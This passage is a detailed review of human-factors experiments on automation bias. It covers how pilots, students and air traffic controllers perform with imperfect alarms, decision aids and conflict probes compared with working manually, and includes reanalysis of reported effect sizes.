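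Whether an aid improves on manual performance also depends on how it fails. The aid's silence reduced the aided group's accuracy by about 38 percentage points per event, and its wrong directions reduced it by about 65. The break-even reliability would have been about 75% if all the failures had been silent, and about 84% if all had been wrong directions. Two equally reliable aids can therefore have opposite effects, one improving on manual performance and the other making it worse. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues), which reports an experiment with an unaided control group, also found that wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice.

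### Conflicting accounts of the result

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick wrote in the abstract of their 1999 article that people without the aid outperformed people with it on a monitoring task. Skitka concluded in the NASA report that the aid modestly improved performance. Rein and colleagues included the 1999 article in their pooled analysis with an effect size of exactly zero.

The first two statements are compatible if the abstract refers to the events on which the aid failed. The researchers chose the six silent events to test whether an aid makes people less watchful. The manual group did far better on these events, so the aid clearly did make people less watchful. The conclusion in the NASA report covers all 100 events.

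The article in Aviation Today has the same emphasis. It reports that the students missed 41% of the silent events with the aid and 3% without it, and that they made errors on 65% of the events for which the aid gave wrong directions. It has no figures for the events on which the aid was right. The students made about five fewer errors with the aid, but a reader of the article would reasonably conclude that they would have been better off without it.

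The zero in Rein and colleagues' pooled analysis seems to stand in for a missing figure. They marked it as an estimate from incomplete reporting and excluded some of the study's other data points. The results in the NASA report imply an effect size of about 0.5 in favor of the aid, which is moderate by the usual guideline. Replacing the zero with this figure matters mainly for understanding this experiment, because Rein and colleagues found that adjusting or removing their estimated values made no meaningful difference to the pooled result.

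The same calculation gives an effect size of about +1.2 for the 88 events on which the aid was right and −1.5 for the six on which it was silent. Someone pooling studies could therefore record a large benefit, a moderate benefit or a large harm for the same 80 people, depending on which events they scored.

The NASA report also contains a smaller inconsistency. Its discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on the silent events as 65%, but the group missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, or 41%, which makes its accuracy 59%. The 41% matches the figure in Aviation Today. The 65% is probably the commission error rate (3.92 out of six) in the wrong place.

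### Training, a prompt and a second person

If the losses come from too little checking, an employer might reduce them by training people to check, reminding them to check, or adding a second person. Skitka tested all three in a second experiment with the same kind of task and aid. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. Over four flights, the aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directions.

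In each pair, one student was the pilot, who did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

The students received one of three kinds of training. Some were told only that they could check the aid's directions against the instruments, as in the first experiment. Others were told that they must check every direction. A third group was given the same instruction, along with an explanation of omission and commission errors, why people make them and how to avoid them. Half of all the students also saw the word "Verify" with every direction from the aid.

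| Training | Wrong directions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Told that they could check | 3.84 |
| Told that they must check | 3.31 |
| Told that they must check, and taught about the errors | 2.59 |

Students who had learned about commission errors made significantly fewer of them, following about a third fewer wrong directions than students with the ordinary training. Neither the "Verify" prompt nor the second person had a significant effect on these errors.

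Skitka also reports that teaching people about the errors worked significantly better than ordering them to check. However, the printed test statistic (F = 12.80) is too large for the averages and spread of scores in the three groups, which imply a value of about 3.8. That value still supports a benefit over the ordinary training, but the difference between 2.59 and 3.31 could well be due to chance.

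Participants made omission errors on an average of 1.85 of the six silent events, or 31%, and neither the training, the prompt nor a partner changed this significantly. If two people each missed 31% of the events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, but the pairs missed far more than that.

Skitka had considered reasons to expect either result. People often perform better on familiar tasks when others are present, but they also tend to make less effort when a group shares the responsibility. In an earlier experiment that Skitka cites, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. The multiplication problems may also have kept the co-pilots from looking at the gauges, and the experiment cannot separate this from reduced effort. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), the journal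 version of the study, likewise reported that pairs and individuals were equally likely to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong directions. Two-person crews of pilots made the same kinds of error in a related NASA simulation, which had no pilots working alone for comparison.

Training may reduce commission errors more than omission errors because a wrong direction, like a false alarm, points people to the instrument that can disprove it. When the aid misses an event, people get no such cue. The "Verify" prompt could not have prevented omissions either, because it appeared only when the aid announced something.

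If teaching people about the errors had worked as well in the first experiment as in the second, it would have reduced the loss from 6.2 events to about 4.9 and raised the aid's net benefit from 5.0 to about 6.2. This assumes the students would have kept following correct directions as readily as before. The second experiment gives no evidence on this, because Skitka reports only the errors on the twelve events where the aid failed. Students who had learned to distrust the aid may also have responded more slowly, or less often, when it was right.

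## Unmanned aircraft and cockpit alarms that left people worse off

Skitka's aid helped people catch more events than it made them miss. In two experiments at the University of Illinois, however, people with an imperfect alarm did worse than people with none. Of the twelve studies that Rein and colleagues pooled, only these two have negative effect sizes.

### Gauges on a simulated drone

In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Flight Control* (2006), Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens had pilots and students fly a simulated unmanned aircraft through waypoints while searching for targets on the ground. Participants also watched four gauges for system failures. The gauges had green and red zones, so reading them took very little thought. An alarm sounded when it registered a failure, correctly or not.

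Rein and colleagues calculated two effect sizes for each of three imperfect versions of the alarm. Negative values mean people did better without the alarm, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Alarm | Failures announced | Alerts that were true | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% reliable, prone to false alarms | 94% | 67% | −0.78*, −0.42 |
| 64% reliable, prone to misses | 67% | 94% | −0.43, −0.68* |
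| 80% reliable | 89% | 89% | −0.33, −0.02 |

The table in the pooled analysis does not label the two measures, but they are presumably the response to failures and the search for targets. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) report that more false alarms worsened pilots' response to failures, and more misses worsened their performance on the other monitoring task. That would explain the one significant effect in each of the first two rows.

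All six values are negative, but those for the 80% reliable alarm are small enough that they could be due to chance. In *Human Factors Implications of UAVs in the National Airspace*, McCarley and Wickens drew on earlier reports of this research to suggest that automation above about 80% reliability can still support both the aided task and others done at the same time. These figures better support the weaker claim that such automation does no clear harm.

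The reliability figures also seem to leave out correct rejections, as with Skitka's aid, and so to understate how often the automation was right. The percentages in the first row fit 16 hits, one miss and eight false alarms in every 25 scored events.

### A harder gauge and a worse alarm

The second experiment used a simpler setup and far more alarm errors. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), a technical report published as a journal article in 2007, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested 32 undergraduates in four groups. Each student used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while monitoring a single gauge, and the two tasks had equal priority.

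The gauge was deliberately hard to read. A bar around its edge showed thousands and a needle showed hundreds, so students had to combine the two to get the value. They compared it with a safe range given as two numbers, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. Each trial lasted 30 seconds, and the reading left the safe range on half of them. After each trial, the screen flashed green or red to show whether the student had been right.

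One group had no aid. For the others, a synthesized voice announced failures, with these results over 80 trials:

| Aid | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 60% reliable, false alarms only | 40 | 0 | 32 | 8 |
| 60% reliable, misses only | 8 | 32 | 0 | 40 |

The experimenters told students whether the aid was perfect and, if not, which kind of error to expect. The next table shows how the groups performed. Sensitivity (d′) is the students' sensitivity, with the aid if they had one.

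| Group | Sensitivity (d′) | Response time | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 3.03 | 0.82 s | 131 |
| Perfect aid | 3.20 | 0.42 s | 98 |
| False alarms only | 2.04 | 1.91 s | 243 |
| Misses only | 2.61 | 0.88 s | 182 |

(The technical report prints the first two tracking means the other way round, but describes the perfect aid as the better of the two.)

Students whose aid gave false alarms were significantly worse at detecting failures than students with no aid, and took more than twice as long to respond. Students whose aid missed failures responded about as quickly as the unaided group. Their d′ was lower, but that difference could be due to chance. The unaided group was significantly better at tracking than the two faulty-aid groups combined. Even the perfect aid only sped up responses and perhaps improved tracking, since unaided students already detected failures very well.

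The faulty aids were much worse at the task than the unaided students. With the report's correction for perfect scores, each aid has a d′ of about 1.4, less than half the unaided group's 3.03. A d′ of 3.03 corresponds to about 93% correct if people are equally inclined to err in either direction. Anyone who always obeyed a faulty aid would have scored 60%.

Dixon and colleagues also report how often students agreed with the aid, which shows where they lost accuracy. With the false-alarm aid, students were right on 93% of the true alerts but only 65% of the false ones, and on about 82% of all trials. The aid lowered their accuracy considerably when it was wrong and did not raise it when it was right.

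With the miss-prone aid, participants were right on about 89% of trials. They caught 95% of the failures that the aid missed, so they did not seem complacent. But when the gauge was normal and the aid was correctly silent, they reported a failure 18% of the time, compared with 7% in the perfect-aid group. Because most of their errors were false alarms on trials where the aid was correct, scoring only the aid's failures would have missed most of their errors.

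#### The size of the harm

Rein and colleagues give effect sizes of −2.23 for detection and −2.37 for response time with the false-alarm aid, the most negative in their analysis, and −1.01 and +0.37 with the miss-prone aid. These values correspond to the technical report's tests, but they seem too large in magnitude by a factor of about 1.4. The usual conversion from a t statistic for two separate groups gives −1.6 and −1.7 for the false-alarm aid, and −0.7 for detection with the miss-prone aid.

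The +0.37 is an estimate, because the technical report gives the test statistic for response time only as below 1. The group means differ very slightly in the opposite direction, at 0.88 seconds with the aid and 0.82 without. The false-alarm aid still made performance worse, with an effect of −1.6, twice what researchers usually call large. But with eight students in a group, the exact size is very uncertain.

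### How each kind of error does harm

Wickens and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 39 student pilots in a drone simulation to see where their attention went. The pilots had easy-to-read gauges and either no alarm, a perfect alarm or one of two alarms described as 60% reliable. One of these gave three false alarms and one miss, and the other gave one false alarm and three misses. Each pilot faced ten system failures and had 30 seconds to report each one.

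Some failures came during simple flying (low workload), others while the pilot was working a camera to inspect a target (high workload).

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, low workload | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Response time, low workload | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
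| Response time, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Ground targets found, low workload | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| Share of gaze on the gauges | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Share of gaze on the camera view | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |

When workload was low, even the faulty alarms helped pilots, who found every failure and found it sooner. When workload was high, pilots with a faulty alarm missed about half the failures, while pilots with no alarm missed very few.

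Pilots responded more slowly to alerts when the alarm was prone to false ones. While inspecting a target, they took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, compared with about 4.5 seconds for pilots with a perfect alarm. They then took about seven seconds longer than the perfect-alarm group to respond after looking, which Wickens and colleagues attribute to checking that the alert was true. The two delays used up more than half of the 30 seconds available, and pilots did not respond to some true alerts in time.

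This is reduced compliance, and it appears in the student experiment too. Students who had heard many false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true one, compared with 0.41 seconds in the perfect-aid group. They usually agreed with true alerts in the end, so the delay probably came from checking a gauge that was slow to read. They still accepted about a third of the false alarms, so the checking was not good enough.

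When the alarm sometimes missed failures, pilots could not rely on its silence, so they checked the raw data themselves. They looked at the gauges more than pilots with no alarm did, and less at the camera view, where the ground targets appeared. They also found fewer targets, though the differences between groups in target detection were only marginally significant. Despite the extra checking, they detected failures no better than the pilots with no alarm.

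However, the misses did not reduce compliance. Pilots with the miss-prone alarm looked at the gauges 4.0 seconds after an alert, as quickly as those with the perfect one. In the student experiment, people with the miss-prone aid agreed with every true alert and responded in only 0.37 seconds.

### False alarms also reduce reliance

Dixon and colleagues tested whether compliance and reliance are independent by measuring tracking error only in the first seconds of each trial, before any failure or false alarm. If the two were independent, students who knew that their aid gave false alarms but never missed a failure could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Yet their tracking error was about two and a half times that of the perfect-aid group, and well above that of students with no aid. The result was the same on the few trials when the aid stayed silent throughout.

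The eye-movement data partly support this. Pilots whose alarm was prone to false alerts looked at the gauges almost as much as pilots with no alarm, and twice as much as pilots with a perfect one. But the extra looking did not clearly reduce how much they looked at the camera view.

Dixon and colleagues offer three explanations, which may all be partly true. Alerts may disrupt attention simply by being frequent. False alarms are also more noticeable than misses, so they may lead people to distrust the whole system without separating its two kinds of error. Finally, people may look at the gauge in advance so that they can judge the next alert more quickly, although their responses were actually slower.

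However, looking at the gauge early would have been sensible in this experiment. The false-alarm aid sounded on 72 of 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. Students could be fairly sure from the start that an alert was coming and that they would need to check it against a hard-to-read gauge. They may therefore have watched the gauge early more because they expected to have to check it than because they distrusted the aid when it was silent. People would not have this reason to look early if an alarm sounded only once an hour.

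The evidence that false alarms are worse than misses is also stronger for the aided task than for the other tasks. In both experiments, participants responded worse to failures with false alarms than with misses. Tracking was worse with false alarms in the student experiment, but not significantly so. In the eye-movement study, the miss-prone group found the fewest ground targets.

### A traffic display where more false alarms seemed to help

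In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe found an advantage for an alarm that gave more false alarms. Student pilots did a joystick tracking task while watching a cockpit traffic display, which shows nearby aircraft. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and pilots had to click on any that would pass within three nautical miles. An imperfect alarm warned them of these conflicts.

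Twelve pilots used an alert with ten false alarms and ten misses across 80 aircraft. In a separate experiment, twelve other pilots used one with 16 false alarms and four misses. Both alerts were 75% reliable.

| Alert setting | Pilots' sensitivity (d′) | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| One false alarm per miss | 1.89 | 273.7 |
| Four false alarms per miss | 3.38 | 244.7 |

Fewer misses probably meant that pilots could ignore the traffic display while the alert was silent, which would explain the better tracking. The large gain in accuracy is harder to explain, because the alert was only slightly more sensitive at the second setting (d′ of 1.54, up from 1.33). Wickens and Colcombe suggest that pilots who responded later saw more of each aircraft's path and so judged it better, but responses were about a second slower only in some conditions. They conclude that much of the gain remains unexplained.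 The two settings were tested in separate experiments with different pilots, so differences between the pilots may have contributed.

The article also conflicts with the dissertation it came from, Colcombe's *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations* (2006), over the tracking result. The dissertation's abstract associates higher false alarm rates with higher tracking error and poorer working memory, but the means for the two tracking experiments support the article. Error fell from 193 to 172 in the easy version of the task and from 354 to 317 in the hard one.

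More importantly, neither experiment had a group without the alert, so the results don't show whether pilots do better with a 75% reliable alert than by hand. They do suggest that the designer of such an alert may do well to accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses.

One possible remedy for false alarms is an alert that shows how serious or certain a threat is. The same pilots also used a version with an intermediate warning for near misses and borderline conflicts, which let them delay looking when the danger was less clear. The added warning did not help in general, and it made tracking slightly worse when the system's errors were evenly balanced.

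#### An alert tested against a manual baseline

A related study did include a manual baseline. In *Effects of conflict alerting system reliability and task difficulty*, Xu, Wickens and Rantanen (2007) had 24 pilots watch encounters between their own aircraft and another on a traffic display and estimate where and when the two would be closest. The pilots had no other task to do at the same time. *Effects of Air Traffic Geometry and Conflict Alerting System Reliability* (Xu, 2004) describes showing new pilots the easy and difficult encounters from an earlier experiment, this time with a three-level alert that was sometimes wrong.

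In an earlier conference paper, *Pilots' Conflict Detection with Imperfect Conflict Alerting System*, Xu, Wickens and Rantanen (2005) reported that about half the pilots depended on the alert and benefited from it. They benefited only on difficult encounters and only when the alert was right, and they did no worse when it was wrong. Under the accounting rule, an aid with that pattern helps at any reliability above zero. However, the alert also led pilots to underestimate the time remaining before the closest approach.

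Rein and colleagues put the alert's reliability at 83% and its effect sizes at +1.06 and +0.13. Neither effect is statistically significant, so the study provides stronger evidence against serious harm than for a large benefit.

### Why the results differ

Reliability, the obvious explanation, accounts for less than the percentages suggest. The traffic alert with four false alarms per miss was 68% reliable if correct rejections are left out, as they seem to have been for the drone alarms. That is hardly better than the drone alarms' 64%. The traffic alert's sensitivity was also close to that of the faulty aids in the student experiment.

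The balance of errors differed much more. The students' false-alarm aid sounded on 90% of trials, and an alert raised the chance of a real failure only from 50% to 56%, so it interrupted people constantly and gave them almost no information. The traffic alert sounded for 58 of 80 aircraft, and about 72% of its alerts were true. A moderate shift toward false alarms can therefore be useful even if an extreme one is harmful.

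Alerts were also easier to check on the traffic display, where a ring marked the three-mile limit around the pilot's own aircraft, so pilots could judge a conflict by eye. The students had to work out the gauge's value and compare it with a numerical range while the tracking target drifted away.

But people need time to make even easy checks. The drone gauges were simple, yet pilots still missed many failures when they were busy with the camera. The same faulty alarms sped up their responses when they were not busy with it. This result is awkward for designers because high workload is usually the reason for installing an alarm.

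Whether an aid helps also depends on how well people would do alone. Unaided pilots in the eye-movement study found 92% of failures under high workload, which left little room for improvement. Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006), in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, tested an aid for a very difficult target search in a drone simulation and found that it improved performance even at 60% reliability. Even there, directing people's attention toward the aided task made performance worse when the aid was prone to false alarms.

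Real events made up about half of all cases in both the student and traffic experiments, so their frequency cannot explain why the results differ. Wickens and Colcombe caution that this frequency limits how far the traffic result applies to real cockpits. If only one aircraft in a hundred were on a conflicting path, with the same hit and false alarm rates, about 2% of the alerts would be true, and pilots would hear some 50 false alarms for every real conflict.

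## Air traffic controllers with fallible conflict detection

An air traffic controller has to find conflicts between any two aircraft in a sector, the block of airspace the controller is responsible for, whereas the pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's experiments only had to find aircraft that would come close to their own. On US long-distance routes, two aircraft are in conflict if they come within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically at the same moment. Controllers read altitudes and speeds from the data block beside each aircraft's symbol on the radar display, judge which paths will meet, and tell pilots to turn, climb or descend. The work grows quickly with traffic, because 10 aircraft make 45 pairs and 20 make 190.

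Rein and colleagues describe two aids that US controllers have had for this task. Conflict Alert projects each aircraft's current speed and heading two or three minutes ahead, and makes the data blocks flash if two aircraft will come too close. The conflict probe also uses flight plans and looks up to 20 minutes ahead. Looking further ahead gives the controller more time to act, but the aircraft are more likely to do something the software did not predict.

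### An alert that failed twice in two hours

In the 1980s, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was planning software that would find conflicts for controllers, who would increasingly monitor the system and step in when it missed something. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) tested whether people could do this. They expected that people with an alert would come to depend on it, and would find the conflicts it missed more slowly and less often than people without one. They also expected the difference to grow over a session.

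Forty students with no air traffic control experience each monitored a simulated radar display for two hours, half of them with the alert. Eight aircraft moved along each of two flight paths that never crossed. Sometimes three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude, which was easy to see. The harder event was two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path, which students could find only by comparing the numbers in the data blocks. They then had to work out whether the two aircraft were on course to meet. Each event stayed on the screen for 90 seconds, and a new one came every 200 seconds on average.

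Judging from the schedule of events, each session had 24 same-altitude pairs, half of them real conflicts. The alert announced all but two of the pairs, which made it about 92% reliable, not counting correct rejections. Both misses were real conflicts, one about 15 minutes into the session and the other in the last 10 to 15 minutes. The experimenters warned the aided students that the alert would miss a few pairs, and told them that catching these was an important part of the job.

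The unaided students saw the same traffic, so Thackray and Touchstone could compare the two groups on the same two conflicts.

| | With the alert | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Found the first conflict that the alert missed | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Found the last conflict that the alert missed | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Average time to find the first | 28.2 s | 14.1 s |
| Average time to find the last | 26.0 s | 23.9 s |

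In total, the aided students found 35 of the 40 conflicts that the alert missed, and the unaided students found 36. The aided group took twice as long to find the first of these, a statistically significant difference. Their times also varied much more, because a few people were very slow. By the end of the session, the difference in time was small and could easily have been due to chance.

The gap narrowed mainly because the unaided students got slower. Their average detection time over all the same-altitude pairs rose from 19.8 seconds in the first hour to 30.4 seconds in the second. The aided students' detection times on the alert's misses stayed about the same. They may have been tiring too, but all of them had found the first miss and so knew from experience that the alert could fail, which may have made them search harder.

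#### The gain in time

Per session, the alert saved students roughly 420 seconds on the conflicting pairs it announced and lost them about 16 seconds on the two it missed. They took an average of 6.6 seconds to locate an announced pair, and this did not change over the session. Including the two missed pairs, they averaged about 8.3 seconds across all 24, compared with about 25 seconds for the unaided students.

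Detection of the two conflicts the alert missed was 2.5 percentage points lower (87.5% versus 90%). Under the accounting rule, the alert would make up for this loss if it raised detection of the 22 announced pairs by just a quarter of a percentage point.

The similar detection rates don't rule out a substantial loss with the alert. For the last missed conflict, detection was 15 out of 20 with the alert and 16 out of 20 without it, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 31 percentage points worse with the alert to 21 points better. But a gain of less than 3 points on the announced pairs would offset even a 31-point loss on both missed conflicts.

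#### Why complacency may not have shown

In the engine-monitoring experiments, complacency appeared only when other tasks competed for attention. Thackray and Touchstone's students had no tracking task or radio calls, and about three minutes passed between events. Besides conflicts, they had to look only for the Xs, which appeared in the same data blocks as the altitudes. An aided student who stopped searching for conflicts would have had no more useful way to spend the time.

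Thackray and Touchstone took the students' steady speed at finding the Xs as a sign that both groups kept scanning the display. It is weaker evidence that they kept searching for conflicts, because a student can notice three Xs at a glance without comparing any altitudes. The unaided group also found the Xs as quickly in the second hour as in the first, even though it got slower at finding conflicts.

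The instructions may also have helped. Thackray and Touchstone suggested that the aided students stayed attentive because they saw themselves mainly as a backup for the computer. By contrast, participants in the 1993 engine-monitoring experiment were told to concentrate on their other tasks. Both groups of students reported similar attentiveness and effort, and both became much more tired and bored. Thackray and Touchstone cautioned that their result might not hold for longer periods or for systems that fail much more rarely, and called for field studies or highly realistic simulations.

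### Experienced controllers and a single missed conflict

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested fully qualified controllers in a more realistic simulation. When the conflict detection aid was reliable, controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload than when they worked by hand. In a second experiment the aid was imperfect, and controllers detected one particular conflict better by hand than with the aid. Eye-movement recordings showed that controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less, which fits the usual account of complacency.

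The simulation may have made complacency more likely. It represented Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots would choose their own heading, altitude and speed and take the main responsibility for staying apart. In Metzger and Parasuraman's description, controllers would manage the flow of traffic and intervene only if two aircraft came too close. Telling an aircraft to climb gives a controller a reason to remember where it is going, but a controller who has given no instructions has to learn this by watching.

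In the first experiment, the aid improved performance when it was right. In the second, it worsened performance when it was wrong. The overall effect therefore depends on how often the aid fails.

The loss has an upper limit, because accuracy on the conflicts a probe misses can't fall by more than 100 percentage points. Suppose a probe announces 95% of conflicts. Even if controllers working manually would have found all of the other 5%, and now find none of them, the probe still raises the total detected as long as it improves detection of the announced conflicts by more than 5.3 points. If it announces only 80%, it has to improve their detection by more than 25 points to guarantee a net gain.

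An improvement of 5.3 points is plausible for students, but it may be impossible for good controllers with light traffic. If they already find 98% of conflicts by hand, a probe can add at most 2 points, and a loss of 40 points on the conflicts it misses is enough to cancel that gain. The stronger case for the probe would then be that it helps controllers find conflicts sooner, reduces their workload or lets them handle more aircraft.

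The errors are easier to weigh here than in Skitka's flight task, where following a wrong direction could be worse than missing an event. A missed conflict is equally dangerous whether or not the probe announced it, unless the probe fails on the kinds of conflict that leave the least time to react, such as those caused by a pilot suddenly leaving the flight plan.

### 25% detected, but no worse than manual work

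In *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (2007), Ericka Rovira and Raja Parasuraman compared the effects of a probe's missed conflicts and false alarms in a related simulation. Controllers directed some aircraft in the usual way, while others maneuvered freely and were not the controllers' responsibility. Rovira and Parasuraman reported that controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with a reliable probe than they did manually. With an imperfect probe, their performance fell significantly, and they felt more confident that they could manage without it. The fall was slightly larger with misses than with false alarms, but this difference was only marginally significant.

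In their 2010 journal article, twelve certified controllers detected 25% of conflicts with the miss-prone probe and 50% with the one that gave false alarms. The article concludes that even a highly reliable probe can seriously harm performance when it errs. Yet Rein and colleagues included the same article in their pooled analysis and found no negative effect for either probe compared with manual work.

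| Probe | Conflicts announced | Alerts that were true | Conflicts detected, as reported in 2010 | Effect size against manual work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prone to misses | 67% | 100% | 25% | +0.07 |
| Prone to false alarms | 100% | 75% | 50% | +0.49 (significant) |

The 25% detection rate and near-zero effect size for the miss-prone probe make little sense if both describe all the conflicts. The probe flagged two-thirds of them, so controllers who found only 25% would have ignored most of its alerts, even though all of them were correct. An effect size of about zero would also mean that certified controllers working manually missed about three-quarters of all conflicts.

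These figures fit together much better if the 25% counts only the conflict that the probe missed. Two announced conflicts and one missed conflict would give a hit rate of 67%. If three of the twelve controllers (25%) found the missed conflict and all twelve responded to the announced ones, they would have found 67% + (33% × 25%), or 75%, of all conflicts. If controllers also find about 75% by hand, the probe has no overall effect, which would be consistent with the +0.07.

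The 50% for the other probe must measure something else, because that probe announced every conflict. Three true alerts and one false one would make 75% of its alerts true. The 50% most likely means that six of the twelve controllers correctly handled the situation with the false alert, either by recognizing that it was false or by finding a real conflict at about the same time. The +0.49 would then reflect the controllers' performance over all the conflicts. This is an inference from the percentages, but it explains how controllers could do badly when the probe erred and still do better overall than without the probe.

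The two accounts also use different baselines. Performance "declined" relative to the reliable probe, whereas the effect sizes compare each imperfect probe with manual work. An imperfect probe can be much worse than a perfect one and still be better than none. The comparison with manual work is the relevant one for an agency deciding whether to install the best probe it can build.

The false-alarm-prone probe did much better here than the false-alarm-prone aid that Dixon and colleagues gave their students. Only one in four of the probe's alerts was false, compared with 44% of the aid's, and the probe could draw attention to a conflict that was hard to find in the traffic.

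### Advice on how to resolve a conflict

Some aids also recommend how to resolve a conflict, for example by suggesting a new altitude for one of the aircraft. Wrong advice might be more harmful than no advice, as it was in Skitka's experiment, because it can lead people to take an action they would not have taken alone.

Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2016), in *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*, tested conflict resolution aids in a simulation with 24 participants, half working with medium traffic and half with heavy traffic. Each participant worked manually, with a reliable aid, and with two versions of an unreliable aid that was right about 80% of the time. The two versions differed in how much time participants had before a secondary conflict, one that arose after the conflict they were resolving.

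The conflict detection aid improved performance and reduced workload compared with manual work in both medium and heavy traffic, even when it was unreliable. It did not reduce participants' situation awareness, their understanding of where the aircraft are and where they are heading. Participants trusted the aid less when it was unreliable, but they depended on it just as much.

An earlier experiment by the same group, published in 2015, found a similar pattern in twelve students with some knowledge of air traffic control. The students resolved conflicts best with a reliable aid, less well with an unreliable one, and worst by hand. Unexpectedly, those using the unreliable aid did better when they had less time.

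These comparisons with manual work include both correct and incorrect advice. At 80% reliability, the aid is right four times as often as it is wrong, so it helps overall if each failure harms performance less than four times as much as each success improves it. Participants may therefore have done worse than by hand when the advice was wrong, and their unchanged dependence on the aid makes this quite plausible. The experiments do show that any such loss was too small to outweigh the benefit of the correct advice.

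Wrong advice may also have done less harm because people could correct for it. In Skitka's task, pressing the wrong button immediately counted as an error, whereas a controller who accepts a poor solution can still see the next conflict developing on the radar display and give another instruction. If this explanation is right, though, results should be better when people have more time. The 2015 experiment found the opposite, possibly because a near conflict is easier to notice than one several minutes away.

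In a conference paper, Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017) extended the work to professional controllers and added a display of the vertical situation, which could help users see the basis for the advice. Novices and professionals both performed better and had better situation awareness with the two aids across traffic loads, even when the advice was imperfect. The benefit is therefore not limited to people who would struggle to do the task by hand.

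#### When software resolves the conflict itself

A more recent experiment also let the software carry out the solution. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people one of two kinds of automation, or both. One highlighted conflicts and near misses and left people to resolve the conflicts. The other resolved the conflicts itself, which makes it a higher degree of automation. The automation failed once.

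Among people who had only the automatic resolver, some missed its failure. The other groups are compared with them below.

| Automation | What failed | Share of people who missed the failure, compared with the resolver alone |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting and resolver | Resolver only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Highlighting and resolver | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points higher |

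People who still had working highlights when the resolver failed also noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner. But when the highlighting failed, people missed the conflict far more often, even if they had to resolve conflicts themselves. Bowden and colleagues conclude that people had relied too much on the highlights to tell them where to look. The failures of an aid that only points things out can thus be harder to notice than those of software that acts on its own, even though the aid may seem the more cautious design.

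Because no group worked manually, this experiment shows which failures people overlook, but not whether they would have caught more without the automation or whether it improved their performance over the whole session.

### A poor conflict probe on the main radar screen

The FAA had a practical reason to ask how reliable a conflict probe must be. US controllers often work in pairs, one at the radar display and the other at a second workstation that shows the probe's alerts. A controller working alone may hardly look at the second screen when traffic is heavy. The alerts would be more useful on the main radar display, but Rein and colleagues note that controllers generally thought too many of them were false or unimportant, and such alerts could be distracting on that display.

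Willems, Masalonis and colleagues (2016), in *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, tested the idea with eight controllers over twelve sessions each. The alerts appeared either on the second workstation only or on both screens. The researchers also varied the radar noise and switched a set of improvements to the conflict probe's algorithms on or off. They had planned to vary the settings that determine which possible conflicts trigger an alert, to find the lowest acceptable reliability. But because of technical problems, those settings stayed the same throughout, and controllers worked with a less reliable probe in more sessions than intended.

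Even so, the probe improved controllers' performance when it was on the main display. It helped most when combined with the improved algorithms. When the alerts were only on the second workstation, controllers did not use them.

The experiment had no condition without the probe, but the sessions in which controllers ignored it come close to a manual baseline, since the traffic and radar picture were the same. By that comparison, a probe with many unwanted alerts was better than none. The evidence is limited because the study had few controllers. It also did not vary the probe's reliability as planned, so it doesn't show how much worse the probe could get before it stopped helping.

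Controllers objected more to yellow alerts than to red ones. A red alert meant that the probe predicted a loss of separation between the aircraft themselves, while a yellow alert meant only that the margins around their predicted positions would come too close. Without the improved algorithms, controllers found the many yellow alerts a nuisance and a distraction. Willems and colleagues expect a display with only red alerts to work well, although controllers also wanted some information about near misses.

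The alerts were also easy to check. A controller could click an indicator in an aircraft's data block to see both predicted flight paths, with the stretch where the aircraft would come too close marked in bold red. Controllers who can see what triggered an alert can quickly reject a bad one.

### Do controllers ignore alerts after many false ones?

Laboratory participants often respond more slowly, or not at all, to an alarm that is frequently false. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) looked for it in radar records of real traffic around 497 conflict alerts at five US facilities. The researchers classified each alert as true or false and recorded whether an aircraft then changed course or altitude, how long that took, and whether the aircraft lost separation.

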